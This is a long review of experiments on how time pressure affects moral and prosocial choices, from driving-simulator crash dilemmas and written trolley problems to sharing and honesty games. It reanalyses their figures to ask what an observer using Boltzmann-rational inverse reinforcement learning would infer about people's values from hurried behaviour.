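Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019), in *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, made the most direct comparison, because they recorded what people did and then asked the same people what was right. Sixteen drivers aged 30 to 55 sat in a full-size car facing projection screens and drove for at least ten uneventful minutes. Then a school bus approached in the opposite lane, and a truck pulled out from behind it into the driver's path. The brakes failed at that moment, so the driver could hit the truck, turn right into barriers or turn left into the bus.

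Afterwards, the drivers watched a video of the scene that stopped before the crash, listed the available options and picked the one they thought most ethical. Eleven of the sixteen (68.75%) picked an option that the researchers classed as sparing the bus, but only seven (43.75%) had spared it while driving. Half the drivers had done what they later called most ethical. These figures imply the following breakdown.

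| Most ethical option, according to the driver | Spared the bus | Steered into the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing the bus | 5 | 6 |
| Steering left, towards the bus | 2 | 3 |

Given these totals, we would expect 7.6 matches on average even if the drivers' actions were unrelated to their judgements. The eight observed matches are therefore no evidence that judgement guided the steering. The results also don't prove that actions systematically differed from judgements. The difference between six mismatches in one direction and two in the other is not statistically significant (p = 0.29), and sixteen people are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

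It is also unclear what the drivers were choosing between. None of them described the crash as an ethical choice, and Pradhan and colleagues aren't sure the drivers noticed the bus, since a truck was coming straight at them. A driver who steered left without seeing the bus doesn't show how much they value the children on it.

Another problem is that the researchers counted braking in people's judgements but not in their actions. When four people named braking as the most ethical option, the researchers counted this as sparing the bus. They ignored braking when they classified what people did at the wheel, because the brakes had failed and fourteen of the sixteen drivers had pressed the pedal. At least two of those four people must therefore have pressed it, and they may have been trying to do what they thought was right.

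### Two seconds to avoid five people

Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making Behind the Wheel*, gave 32 drivers a simpler problem. Each drove through fog at about 45 miles an hour in a simulator. The screens went black for two seconds at a time to imitate glances away from the road. Five pedestrians appeared on a crossing ahead two seconds before the car would reach them. The left lane was empty for half the drivers, while for the other half one pedestrian was crossing from the left, so steering left would kill one person instead of five.

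Only 43% of the first group spared the five people by hitting the one. In the second group, 62.5% steered into the empty lane, and the rest ran over five people. These percentages are imprecise because each group had 16 drivers, and the 95% confidence intervals are 20% to 69% and 35% to 83%, respectively.

The empty lane is the most useful part of the experiment because almost nobody thinks they should hit five people when they could hit none. The six drivers who hit the five pedestrians must have failed to see them, notice the empty lane, decide or steer in time. Samuel and colleagues argue that two seconds should have been enough, citing estimates that 95% of drivers respond to this kind of hazard within 1.7 seconds. But a driver who takes 1.7 seconds to respond has only 0.3 seconds left to move the car out of the way.

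The researchers can't say which of these things went wrong, because they didn't record steering or braking. They did track the drivers' eyes. In the group with one pedestrian on the left, fewer drivers looked at the right edge of the crossing as the crash approached, which Samuel and colleagues take as a sign that stress narrowed the drivers' attention. However, that group's glances to the left didn't change detectably, and neither did glances in either direction in the group with the empty lane.

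After the drive, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that vehicles should try to protect as many pedestrians as possible. Those who hit one person to spare five averaged 4.43, and those who hit the five averaged 4.0. In the group with the empty lane, the averages were 4.38 and 4.33. Neither difference was statistically significant. Nearly everyone seems to have endorsed the principle, including people who had just hit five pedestrians, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

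Samuel and colleagues also report that the utilitarian drivers, who harmed fewer people, agreed less than the others that it is right to harm one person to save many, with averages of 2.87 and 3.35. The labels are probably switched, because those averages are possible only if the first group had 15 people and the second had 17, but 17 drivers made the utilitarian choice and 15 did not. If so, the utilitarian drivers agreed slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19).

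Samuel and colleagues argued that the drivers would have chosen differently with more time. To support this, they compared the drivers with participants in a 2012 virtual-reality experiment by Navarrete and colleagues, 89% of whom sacrificed one person to save five. Samuel and colleagues describe these participants as drivers who had four seconds, but according to Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues (2014), in *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations*, they were bystanders at a railway switch. The two experiments therefore differed in participants, vehicle, point of view and required action, as well as in the time available. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 43% and 89% comes from the two-second difference in time.

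### What an observer would infer from the swerves

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can turn these percentages into values. If β = 1, the difference in value between two options is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. For the drivers who had to choose between five people and one, the odds of sparing the five were 43 to 57, so the inferred value of sparing the five minus that of sparing the one is ln(43/57), or −0.28.

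| Choice | Share who harmed fewest | Inferred value of doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Five people or one, two seconds | 43% | −0.28 |
| Five people or one, railway experiment | 89% | +2.09 |
| Five people or an empty lane, two seconds | 62.5% | +0.51 |

Taken literally, the first row means that drivers would slightly rather kill five people than one. The last row means that they care less about five lives than the coffee drinker cared about having fresh coffee instead of instant. Assuming that hurried people choose more carelessly would not fix the first row, because a lower β moves the negative inferred value further from zero.

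Together, the two simulator results imply that sparing one person is worth more than sparing five. If sparing five people is worth 0.51, and sparing five instead of one is worth −0.28, then sparing the one must be worth 0.79.

A designer might try to repair the model by adding a cost for steering left. If every pedestrian has the same value v and steering costs s, the two results give

5v − v − s = −0.28

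5v − s = 0.51

The solution is v = 0.79 and s = 3.44. Five lives are now worth five times as much as one, which is more sensible, but the penalty for turning the wheel is as large as the penalty for running over more than four people. That may be a reasonable measure of how hard it is to change lanes in two seconds, but it is a grotesque description of what drivers value, and the data don't show which interpretation is right.

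A better model would allow for drivers who can't respond. If that was true of the six out of sixteen who missed the empty lane, and of the same proportion of the other group, then only ten drivers in the other group had a choice between five people and one. Seven of those ten spared the five, which gives an inferred value of ln(7/3) = +0.85. Under this model, the swerves that had seemed to show a slight preference for killing five people are evidence of a fairly clear preference for saving them.

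This calculation is based on 32 people and assumes that the failure rate was the same in both groups, so +0.85 isn't a reliable estimate either. But it shows that the sign of the inferred value can depend on the behavioural model. The model could be corrected only because the experimenters had included an empty lane, where they already knew what drivers wanted. Recordings of real crashes seldom include a similar check.

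### Weaker values or more mistakes

*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) compared short and long decision times within one experiment. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 105 people drove down a suburban road with obstacles in one or both lanes. The obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. Each participant used the arrow keys to choose a lane, nine times with four seconds to respond and nine times with one second.

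The researchers gave every obstacle a single number, its "value of life". They predicted each choice mainly from the difference between two of these numbers, using the same formula as Boltzmann rationality. When people had four seconds to decide, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 means people would spare the boy about 65% of the time. The model correctly predicted 92% of the choices people made with four seconds and 81% with one second.

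When people had only one second, the range of the fitted values halved. They also made obvious mistakes more often. When one lane was empty, they hit the only obstacle 12.0% of the time with one second, compared with 2.8% with four seconds.

The halved range has three possible explanations. People in a hurry may care half as much about the difference between a boy and a dog. They may care just as much but choose more carelessly (a lower β). Or they may decide exactly as they would with more time but sometimes press the wrong key. The first two can't be distinguished from behaviour, because choices depend only on β multiplied by value. The third predicts slightly different choices, which this table shows for three strengths of preference, assuming that 12% of key presses are wrong.

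| Difference in value | No time pressure | Values or β halved | Same values, 12% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 65% | 58% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 87% |

Pressing the wrong key affects strong preferences most, because it stops anyone from sparing the preferred obstacle more than 88% of the time. With halved values, stronger preferences still produce more reliable choices. Sütfeld and colleagues found that the fast condition made the two ends of the scale, the empty lane and the groups, harder to distinguish from their neighbours, which is some evidence for wrong key presses. But the two explanations' predictions differ by only a few percentage points, and the researchers had about six choices for each pair of obstacles. They write that they cannot tell whether hurried decisions are really less clear-cut or just contain more errors.

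The researchers could rule out errors caused by running out of time, because these would have kept people in their original lane more often. Instead, hurried people changed lanes slightly more, and were about as likely to swerve into the more valuable obstacle as to fail to swerve away from it. The drivers who hit five people beside an empty lane made a different kind of mistake by carrying straight on. A designer therefore can't apply an error rate measured with arrow keys to people using a steering wheel.

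In a follow-up, *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019), Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues asked 93 people to choose between pedestrians of different ages and sexes. People strongly preferred to save the young, sparing children in about 90% of cases and the elderly in about 10%. Cutting the time to decide from about four seconds to between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds weakened this preference. Again, the researchers couldn't tell whether this came from mistakes, such as misjudging someone's age, or from an interrupted moral evaluation. Some participants said they took longer to tell elderly people from other adults in the realistic scenes than in text, so difficulty recognising the pedestrians may explain at least part of the effect.

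### A longer look at the road

Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, tested whether more time helps. They recruited 31 undergraduates to use a desktop simulator with a steering wheel, and based their scenarios on the one with the truck and the school bus. Overall, participants made the utilitarian choice 44% of the time at four seconds, 74% at five and 61% at seven.

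These times measure how far away the oncoming vehicles were when they appeared, not how long the students had to decide. The students had longer to study the road, but the rear vehicle always pulled out only two seconds before impact, so they had just those two seconds to react to the emergency.

Splitting the results by which vehicle pulled out makes the rise and fall easier to understand. The researchers treated turning right as the utilitarian choice when the truck pulled out, and turning left when the bus did.

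| Time in view | Truck pulls out | Bus pulls out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 65% | 23% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| 7 seconds | 90% | 32% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues found that participants turned right about twice as often as left, which they attribute to driving on the right in the United States. This habit looks like concern for the bus passengers in the first column and disregard for them in the second. Similarly, a driver who always went straight would score 100% in one column and 0% in the other, because going straight counts as sparing the bus when the truck pulls out and as hitting it when the bus pulls out.

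Every student also saw the six scenes in the same order. The truck scenes came in the order four, five and seven seconds, so the rise from 65% to 90% could be due to practice rather than the extra time. The bus scenes came in the order five, seven and four seconds, and the percentages fell from 65% to 32% to 23%. The students may have learned to turn right or hold their course as the experiment went on. An observer who had seen only the truck scenes would have inferred that the students had a growing concern for bus passengers.

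### Quick choices that match slow ones

Haste doesn't always disrupt people's choices. Skulmowski and colleagues put 66 students in the driver's seat of a virtual trolley and gave them 2.5 seconds to respond, slightly longer than the drivers in the fog had. Ten people stood on the track ahead and one on a side track, so the students had to press a key to save the ten. They pressed it in 96% of trials. Fifty-five of the 66 students saved the ten every time, and one never did.

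By then the students had practised the controls and faced dozens of choices between single people, so they knew roughly what was coming, and they only had to press a key. Their results suggest that two and a half seconds is long enough to act on a simple value when the scene is familiar and the action is easy. This supports the view that the drivers in the fog mostly failed to see or steer, and didn't care less about five people than one. Drivers don't get to practise for real crashes in this way, so it is harder to learn their values from what they do in one.

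Four seconds seems to be enough time for people to make the choices they would make without a time limit. In another experiment with 85 people, Sütfeld and colleagues compared virtual-reality choices made within about four seconds with choices made at an ordinary screen with no time limit. They found no clear difference, and people with unlimited time mostly answered within four seconds anyway. People also chose similarly whether they saw realistic scenes or read written descriptions. These results are encouraging for IRL, at least where drivers have a few seconds and two obvious options. But the participants with no time limit still made one quick choice after another, which is very different from thinking an issue through.

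When people's actions do differ from their judgements, haste isn't necessarily the reason. *Virtual Morality*, by Francis, Howard and colleagues, used the footbridge dilemma, in which saving several people requires pushing someone to their death. More people pushed in virtual reality than approved of pushing when they read about it. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 papers by Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), reports that in the first of the two studies 70% pushed and 20% called it acceptable. Both groups had ten seconds to respond. The actions were more utilitarian than the judgements, the reverse of what Samuel and colleagues suspected of their drivers.

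### Hurried judgements without a steering wheel

If haste only made people clumsy, it should have no effect when they can answer with a click. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) tested something close to this by asking people what a self-driving car should do. In the first study, the car would kill either one passenger or one pedestrian, and people clicked on the picture of the outcome they thought was right. Of those given five seconds, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given 30 seconds.

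Random mistakes can't explain this difference. Someone who clicks at random picks each outcome half the time, so more mistakes would have moved the hurried group towards 50%, but it was further from 50% than the unhurried group. In the Boltzmann model, the strength of the preference for sparing the pedestrian was ln(78.5/21.5) = 1.30 for hurried people and 0.55 for people with more time. Haste made this preference look more than twice as strong, whereas in the virtual car it made preferences look half as strong. Assuming that hurried people choose more randomly would therefore correct for haste in some situations and mislead the observer in others.

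The difference was largest when the car had two passengers and participants imagined themselves as the pedestrian. Only 4.3% of the hurried group sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 60.0% of those with more time. An observer who saw only the quick answers would have badly misjudged what most people chose when they had time to think.

These online figures probably exaggerate the effect. The software let people answer after their time had run out, so Frank and colleagues removed anyone in the five-second group who took longer than seven seconds and anyone in the 30-second group who took less than seven. In the first study this excluded a quarter of the participants. The exclusions also left quick deciders in one group and slow deciders in the other, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of people in each group rather than from the time limit.

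The researchers then ran a laboratory experiment with 128 people in Denmark and excluded nobody from the analysis. Each person made 84 choices involving different numbers of passengers and pedestrians, with a software-enforced limit of either five seconds or a minute for each. Participants who imagined themselves as observers sacrificed the pedestrians 39% of the time when hurried and 50% when not. The effect was similar for those who imagined being pedestrians, but only three percentage points for those who imagined being passengers. This is the best evidence in the driving literature that haste can change a moral choice in a consistent direction, though the change is fairly modest.

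Other studies give this some support. *Think Fast* (Miles) found that people with a seven-second limit were 1.23 times more likely to avoid pedestrians. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment with 60 people on a virtual mountain road, in which a limit of five seconds instead of 30 made drivers more willing to sacrifice themselves for a pedestrian. *Evaluating Human Decisions During Time and Actor Independent Variables* (Walker, 2020) found the same in an online survey but not in a later virtual-reality study, and concluded that the survey result was a fluke.

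Frank and colleagues favour the explanation that people in a hurry fall back on a simple rule, such as never hitting a pedestrian, and weigh up the numbers only when they have time. If it is right, a quick choice is evidence of a person's values, but mostly of the rules they have learned. Text experiments with time limits test this explanation more directly.

Slower answers also may not reflect people's values more accurately, because extra time lets people consider how they will look as well as what they value. Skulmowski and colleagues found that their students came to sacrifice more men than women over repeated trials, and that this tendency was slightly stronger in students who were keen to give socially approved answers.

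### Whether cars should copy drivers

Many of these researchers wanted to know how to program self-driving cars. Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) argue that a car's choices in unavoidable crashes should be based on human decisions made in the same context, because people's moral judgements change so much from one context to another. But they conclude that when time is very short, an algorithm can make a much better decision than a person.

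The two claims are compatible if "context" means the scene on the road and not the driver's limitations. A self-driving car can compare its options in milliseconds, so there is no reason for it to reproduce the mistakes of someone who had one second. We excuse a driver who makes a bad choice in an instant, as Sütfeld and colleagues point out, but engineers have years to prepare, and their choice may end up in millions of cars. On this view, a company should learn from what people do when they have at least four seconds to decide, and ignore their emergency swerves.

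Samuel and colleagues also suggest that a car might take over from a driver who has too little time, and make the choice the driver would have preferred. They acknowledge that most drivers don't want a machine making ethical decisions for them. The proposal also depends on knowing this preference, which their experiment didn't measure. Avoiding five people by using an empty lane is an easy case, because nobody would object. For the choice between five people and one, the car's designers would need evidence of drivers' preferences other than the way they swerve.

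Darius-Aurel Frank, lead author on the study of hurried judgements, similarly warned that we can't assume our intuitive moral decisions are "the ones that we would ultimately go for" (Schrøder, 2019, *Is AI ready to make life and death decisions?*, Aarhus University).

Copying slower choices also has difficulties. The people who saved children in 90% of cases and the elderly in 10% were mostly consistent, whether they had four seconds or no time limit. But a German government ethics commission had ruled out using age or sex to decide whom a car should hit, so a car that copied those choices would have broken the commission's rules.

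People's considered answers also depend on where they imagine themselves. In the Danish laboratory, participants who had a minute for each choice sacrificed the pedestrians 58% of the time when they imagined being passengers and 43% when they imagined being pedestrians. A manufacturer would not learn which of those answers to use by giving participants more time, and its customers will mostly be thinking as passengers.

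## Experiments on haste in helping, sharing and moral judgement

Haste can interfere in fewer ways when a person only has to stop walking, click a button or give away some money than when they are driving. A driver who hits five pedestrians in the fog may not have seen them, or may have run out of time to steer. Experiments with simpler actions are therefore a better test of whether haste changes what people choose, and not just how well they carry out their choice.

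### Seminary students in a hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk and walked to the building next door to record it. Before the walk, an assistant told some students that they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, a man working for the researchers sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, and coughed and groaned as the student went by.

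| What the assistant said | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Go straight over | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Already late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

These group sizes are the ones that fit both the percentages and the average scores, which are all that Darley and Batson printed. An error in assigning students made the middle group too large, so the famous comparison between the students with time to spare (63% helped) and those who were late (10%) involves only 18 people. The difference is just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Hurry probably reduced helping, but the true rates could be anywhere from 24% to 91% for students with time to spare, and from almost zero to 45% for those who were late.

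About half the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man after a priest has walked past him. The others were going to talk about careers. Ten of the 19 students assigned the parable offered help, compared with six of the 21 assigned careers. Because this difference was not statistically significant, Darley and Batson concluded that thinking about the parable had not increased helping. But the data are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of six percentage points in the share who helped to a rise of 54. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data in 1975 and disputed the conclusion. A later experiment, *Who helps the samaritan*, repeated the religious part of the study but not the hurry. Christian undergraduates who had read kind verses from the Bible were no more likely than others to help someone pick up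 dropped envelopes, at least when that person wasn't wearing a hijab.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would infer that helping was worth ln(5/3) = 0.51 to the students with time to spare and ln(1/9) = −2.20 to those who were late. As with the hurried answers about self-driving cars, a lower β can't explain the change, because it would only have moved the rate from 63% towards 50%.

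In another model that fits equally well, helping was worth the same to everyone, but 84% of the late students never registered that the man might need help. The other 16% would help at the usual rate of 63%, which again gives 10% overall. The interviews afterwards partly support this model. Almost all the students said, when they thought back, that the man might have needed help, but many hadn't realised this as they passed him.

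Other students did seem to have decided not to stop, and they arrived anxious. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying because someone was waiting for them, so they had to choose between helping the man and helping the researcher. They might have defended that choice later, but nobody asked them what a person in their position ought to do, so we don't know whether the late students acted against their considered judgement.

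### Moral dilemmas against the clock

In written dilemmas, people only have to say what is right. Many researchers who limited the time for answering were testing the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that the thought of doing violence to someone triggers a quick emotional refusal. He argues that people need slower reasoning to overrule this refusal and save a larger number. If he is right, people in a hurry should give fewer utilitarian answers.

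Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave ten dilemmas to 67 psychology students in Basel. The students took about 28 seconds to read each dilemma. Half then had at most eight seconds to say whether the proposed action was right, while the other half had to think for three minutes. Three of the dilemmas involved killing someone by force as a means of saving others, such as throwing a passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat. In these, 52% of the hurried answers were "no", compared with 31% of the slow ones. Time made no detectable difference in the other seven. In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig told 80 students either to answer quickly or to think hard, and got almost the same figures (50% and 32%).

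Random clicking is an unlikely explanation. Nearly all the hurried answers to those three dilemmas would have to be random to reach 52%, yet the same students said "no" only 21% of the time to two of the others. Deliberate reasoning may not be the explanation either. Suter and Hertwig distracted another 34 students for three minutes and then asked for an intuitive answer. These students said "no" 31% of the time, the same as those who had spent the three minutes thinking.

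Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States (*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 2016). Half had to answer each of four dilemmas within 35 seconds, while the others had to wait 35 seconds before answering. On average, 48.6% of hurried answers and 45.3% of slow ones were utilitarian, a difference that could be due to chance. Haste made people more willing to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five others (25% compared with 15%), the reverse of what Greene's theory predicts. But it made them slightly less willing to throw an injured passenger out of a lifeboat (46% compared with 51%).

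The deadlines in the two experiments were more similar than they look. Tinghög and colleagues' 35 seconds included reading time, so people who read at the speed of the Basel students had about seven seconds left to decide. The slow groups differed more, because the Basel students had to think for three minutes, while Tinghög and colleagues' slow group could answer as soon as the hurried group's time ran out. The weaker contrast between Tinghög and colleagues' hurried and slow groups might explain a smaller effect, but it can't explain why the footbridge result went the other way. Part of the Basel result may also be due to chance, since it depends on three dilemmas and small groups of students.

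The time limit did make people worse at a simple problem. In a separate session, Tinghög and colleagues asked people to choose between a small bowl in which 10% of the jellybeans would win a prize and a large bowl in which 9% would. Of the people given seven seconds to answer, 33.8% chose the worse bowl, compared with 18.3% of those who had to wait.

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies of such dilemmas, with 14,003 participants. Some studies set time limits, while others made careful thought easier or harder in other ways, such as by having people remember a string of digits. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene's theory predicts (p = 0.057). Even if that effect is real, a randomly chosen person with a better chance to think would give more utilitarian answers than a randomly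 chosen person with a worse chance only about 52% of the time. Small studies with contrary results also seem to be missing from the literature, and one standard correction for this brings the average to −0.02. Most of the variation was between results from the same study, much as Tinghög and colleagues found different effects in different dilemmas.

Tinghög and colleagues suggest that the effect may be missing because people apply simple rules, such as not doing harm, that they worked out years before the experiment. If so, a quick answer could reflect a great deal of earlier thought, which would be encouraging for IRL. But this would apply only to situations that the person's rules already cover.

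### Whether people are kinder without time to think

Some psychologists think people are more generous when they must decide quickly. If so, an observer who wanted to learn people's kinder values should watch them make quick decisions.

Most of the evidence comes from games about sharing. In a typical version, four strangers each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar contributed earns the group $2 but returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people contributed more when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. They argued that people cooperate out of habit, because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and realise only on reflection that selfishness earns them more in the game.

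The researchers excluded from the analysis the many people in the hurried group who missed the deadline. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* describes a concern that excluding them undermines random assignment. For example, suppose half of all people are generous and contribute 80% of their money, the other half are cautious and contribute 40%, and time pressure doesn't change what anyone contributes. If 70% of the generous people meet the deadline but only 30% of the cautious ones do, those who meet it contribute 68% on average. The group that waited contributes 60%, so time pressure appears to raise contributions by eight percentage points.

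In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014), Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester found no effect of time pressure. They then proposed a much larger test. For the resulting *Registered Replication Report* (2017), researchers ran the critical part of the experiment 21 times, registering their plans in advance. The result depended on whether the analysis included people who had broken the time limits. The figures show how many percentage points more the hurried group contributed.

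| People in the analysis | Original experiment | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who kept to the time limits | +15.3 | +10.4 |
| Everyone | +8.6 | −0.4 |

The replications reproduced the original finding only when they excluded participants who missed the deadline. The best explanation is that people who decide in time tend to be more generous to begin with, and that the deadline itself makes no difference.

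Some newer evidence supports the habit theory. *Is intuition really cooperative?* describes an experiment designed to reduce missed deadlines, in which people still cooperated more under time pressure. This design avoids the main objection, but the paper notes that the result is unusual. Of 27 earlier studies that manipulated time in such games, 12 came from groups unconnected with the original researchers, and none of those 12 found a positive effect.

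The effect also depends on details that shouldn't matter if haste revealed that people's first impulse is kind. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found the effect when they described the game as a competition but not when they used the standard description. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* argues that the usual ten-second limit is too long, because people can think for as long as they like on the instruction page before the clock starts. When the researchers put the time limit on the instruction page, cooperation fell. The drop might reflect a selfish first impulse, but some people may not have finished working out what cooperating meant.

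Haste has little effect on simpler choices about giving. Tinghög and colleagues let people keep a small sum, such as $2.50 or €5, or give it to a charity. People with seven seconds to decide gave it away 44.1% of the time, and people who had to wait did so 46.3% of the time, a difference well within chance. The difference between the sexes was much larger. Across all of their experiments, men gave the money away 41.3% of the time and women 56.4%. An observer could evidently learn something from both quick and slow choices about who gives more.

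Haste seems to make people punish others less carefully. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, people played a game in which each player could cooperate with or take advantage of the other, and then punish them. Under time pressure, players punished less often for the moral purpose of promoting cooperation. They also punished cooperative partners more, and became more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened in the game. An observer who ignored the deadline might think the players disliked cooperative people.

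### Honesty under time pressure

Research on honesty has followed a similar course. In 2012 Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting a higher number. People reported higher numbers when they had little time, which suggested that their first impulse was to lie and that being honest required thought. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues combined 73 results on intuition and lying. They found that encouraging people to act on intuition led more of them to lie when the lie harmed no particular person, but had no detectable effect when there was an identifiable victim.

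Van der Cruyssen and colleagues then repeated one of the original die experiments in two preregistered studies, published in 2020. Time pressure did not increase cheating among the 428 people in the first study or the 297 in the second. Haste may still encourage some kinds of lying, since the meta-analysis covers many more kinds of task, but the die experiment is no longer good evidence that it does.

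### Why a fast choice may only be an easy one

Some researchers infer motives from how long people take to choose when nobody is hurrying them. They reason that if people make generous choices faster than selfish ones, generosity must be their first impulse. Tinghög and colleagues cite two such studies with opposite results. Faster choices were more generous in the one with 1,508 people and more selfish in the one with 74.

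Krajbich and colleagues showed in 2015 why response times can't settle whether people are instinctively selfish or generous. People take longer to choose between options that they value almost equally, whichever they pick. For example, someone might agree at once to give up $1 so that a stranger gets $10, and refuse just as quickly to give up $9 for the same purpose. This person would seem instinctively generous in an experiment that offered only the first kind of choice, and instinctively selfish in one that offered only the second. Krajbich and colleagues could produce, remove or reverse the link between speed and selfishness by changing the choices they offered.

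Baron, Gürçay and colleagues (2012), in *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times*, applied the same idea to moral dilemmas. They borrowed a formula from ability testing:

P(utilitarian answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(d − a))

Here a is the person's tendency to give utilitarian answers and d is how hard the dilemma makes it to give one. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 for two options whose values differ by a − d. If d is 1, a person with a = 3 gives the utilitarian answer 88% of the time, and a person with a = −1 gives the other answer 88% of the time. Both should answer quickly. Baron and colleagues found that people took longest when a and d were equal and the two answers therefore equally likely. Baron and Gürçay later analysed 26 experiments and found that response time did not reliably predict which answer people gave.

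People who meet a deadline may be the ones who find the choice easy, so a fast choice is better evidence of a strong preference than of a first impulse.

### What random noise would predict

The easiest way to allow for haste in IRL is to lower β. In the jellybean problem, wrong answers rose from 18.3% to 33.8%, which suggests lowering β to roughly 45% of its original value. The table applies the same reduction to the other choices.

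| Choice | With more time | Predicted under time pressure | Observed under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the worse bowl of jellybeans | 18% | 34% | 34% |
| Push a stranger off a footbridge to save five | 15% | 31% | 25% |
| Turn a trolley towards one person to save five | 59% | 54% | 66% |
| Divert fumes from three patients to one | 55% | 52% | 59% |
| Throw an injured passenger out of a lifeboat | 51% | 50% | 46% |
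| Give the money to charity | 46% | 48% | 44% |
| Help the man in the doorway | 63% | 56% | 10% |

The first row fits exactly because β was chosen to match it. The exact predictions for the other rows don't mean much, since those choices involved different tasks and deadlines, but noise should move every percentage towards 50%. Apart from the jellybeans, only the footbridge figure moved that way. The changes for the fumes, the lifeboat and the charity are small enough to be due to chance, but those for the trolley and the man in the doorway are harder to attribute to chance.

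Lowering β is reasonable where haste mainly causes mistakes, as it did with the jellybeans and when people in the virtual car hit the only obstacle beside an empty lane. It fails where haste stops people noticing something or makes them fall back on a habit, because the observer will then mistake the change in behaviour for a preference. A designer can't correct for this by assuming that hurried people are always kinder, more selfish or more attached to rules, since the experiments gave conflicting results on all three.

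A better model would have to include what hurried people notice and what they are used to doing, but the evidence on habit is still thin. Habits would also differ between people. Cone and Rand describe earlier work in which time pressure had less effect on people who had played many of these games before, presumably because they had learned that selfish choices earn more. If so, the same deadline could make a newcomer more generous without changing an experienced player's choice, even if both would say they ought to do the same thing.

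## Experiments that infer real people's preferences

Several groups have tried to keep IRL by adding terms for temptation, caution, missed options or limited thinking to their models of behaviour. These terms should help the models predict people's actions more accurately, but that doesn't show that the inferred reward is right, because rival explanations of the same behaviour can predict it equally well. To test the reward, researchers need another record of what the person wanted, such as their own account or a goal the experimenter assigned. Few of these experiments had such a record. For each model, researchers also have to assume which actions count as mistakes, because behaviour alone can't show this.

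### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried to infer what people want when they give in to temptation or are wrong about the facts. One of their examples is a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. An observer who treats errors as random would conclude that this person values smoking.

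They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides each reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

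Evans and colleagues applied this to characters walking around a small map with places to eat. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose a doughnut is worth 8 to her when she eats it and −5 one step later, while the café meal is worth 2 when she eats it and 4 one step later.

| Where Alice is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 8 steps from the doughnuts and 11 from the café | 0.39 | 0.47 |
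| At the doughnut shop, 3 steps from the café | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Total without discounting | 3 | 6 |

Economists call Alice naive because she plans as if she will still feel the same way at the shop door. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, which means she predicts that she will change her mind. She knows the short route will end in a doughnut, worth 0.39 to her now. A detour that avoids the shop takes two more steps but is worth 0.41, so she takes it.

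An observer who sees only the route has to work out the rewards, the beliefs and the bias together. Evans and colleagues used Bayesian IRL, but their program calculated a probability for each full description of a person, not just for each reward. A description included the reward for each place, what the person believes about which places are open, the value of k, whether they are naive, sophisticated or neither, and how randomly they choose. From Alice's route, the program inferred that she was either naive or choosing very randomly. If she was naive, she must have preferred the café enough to set off for it, but not enough to resist the doughnuts. When the map included a closed noodle shop, Beth might also have taken her route because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

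Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same routes. In one experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the character liked the café. They rated temptation as the best of four explanations for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's. In another, 71 people saw a single route with no background and wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. People seem to have recognised weak will mainly when they already knew what the character wanted, whereas an IRL system has to infer what the person wants.

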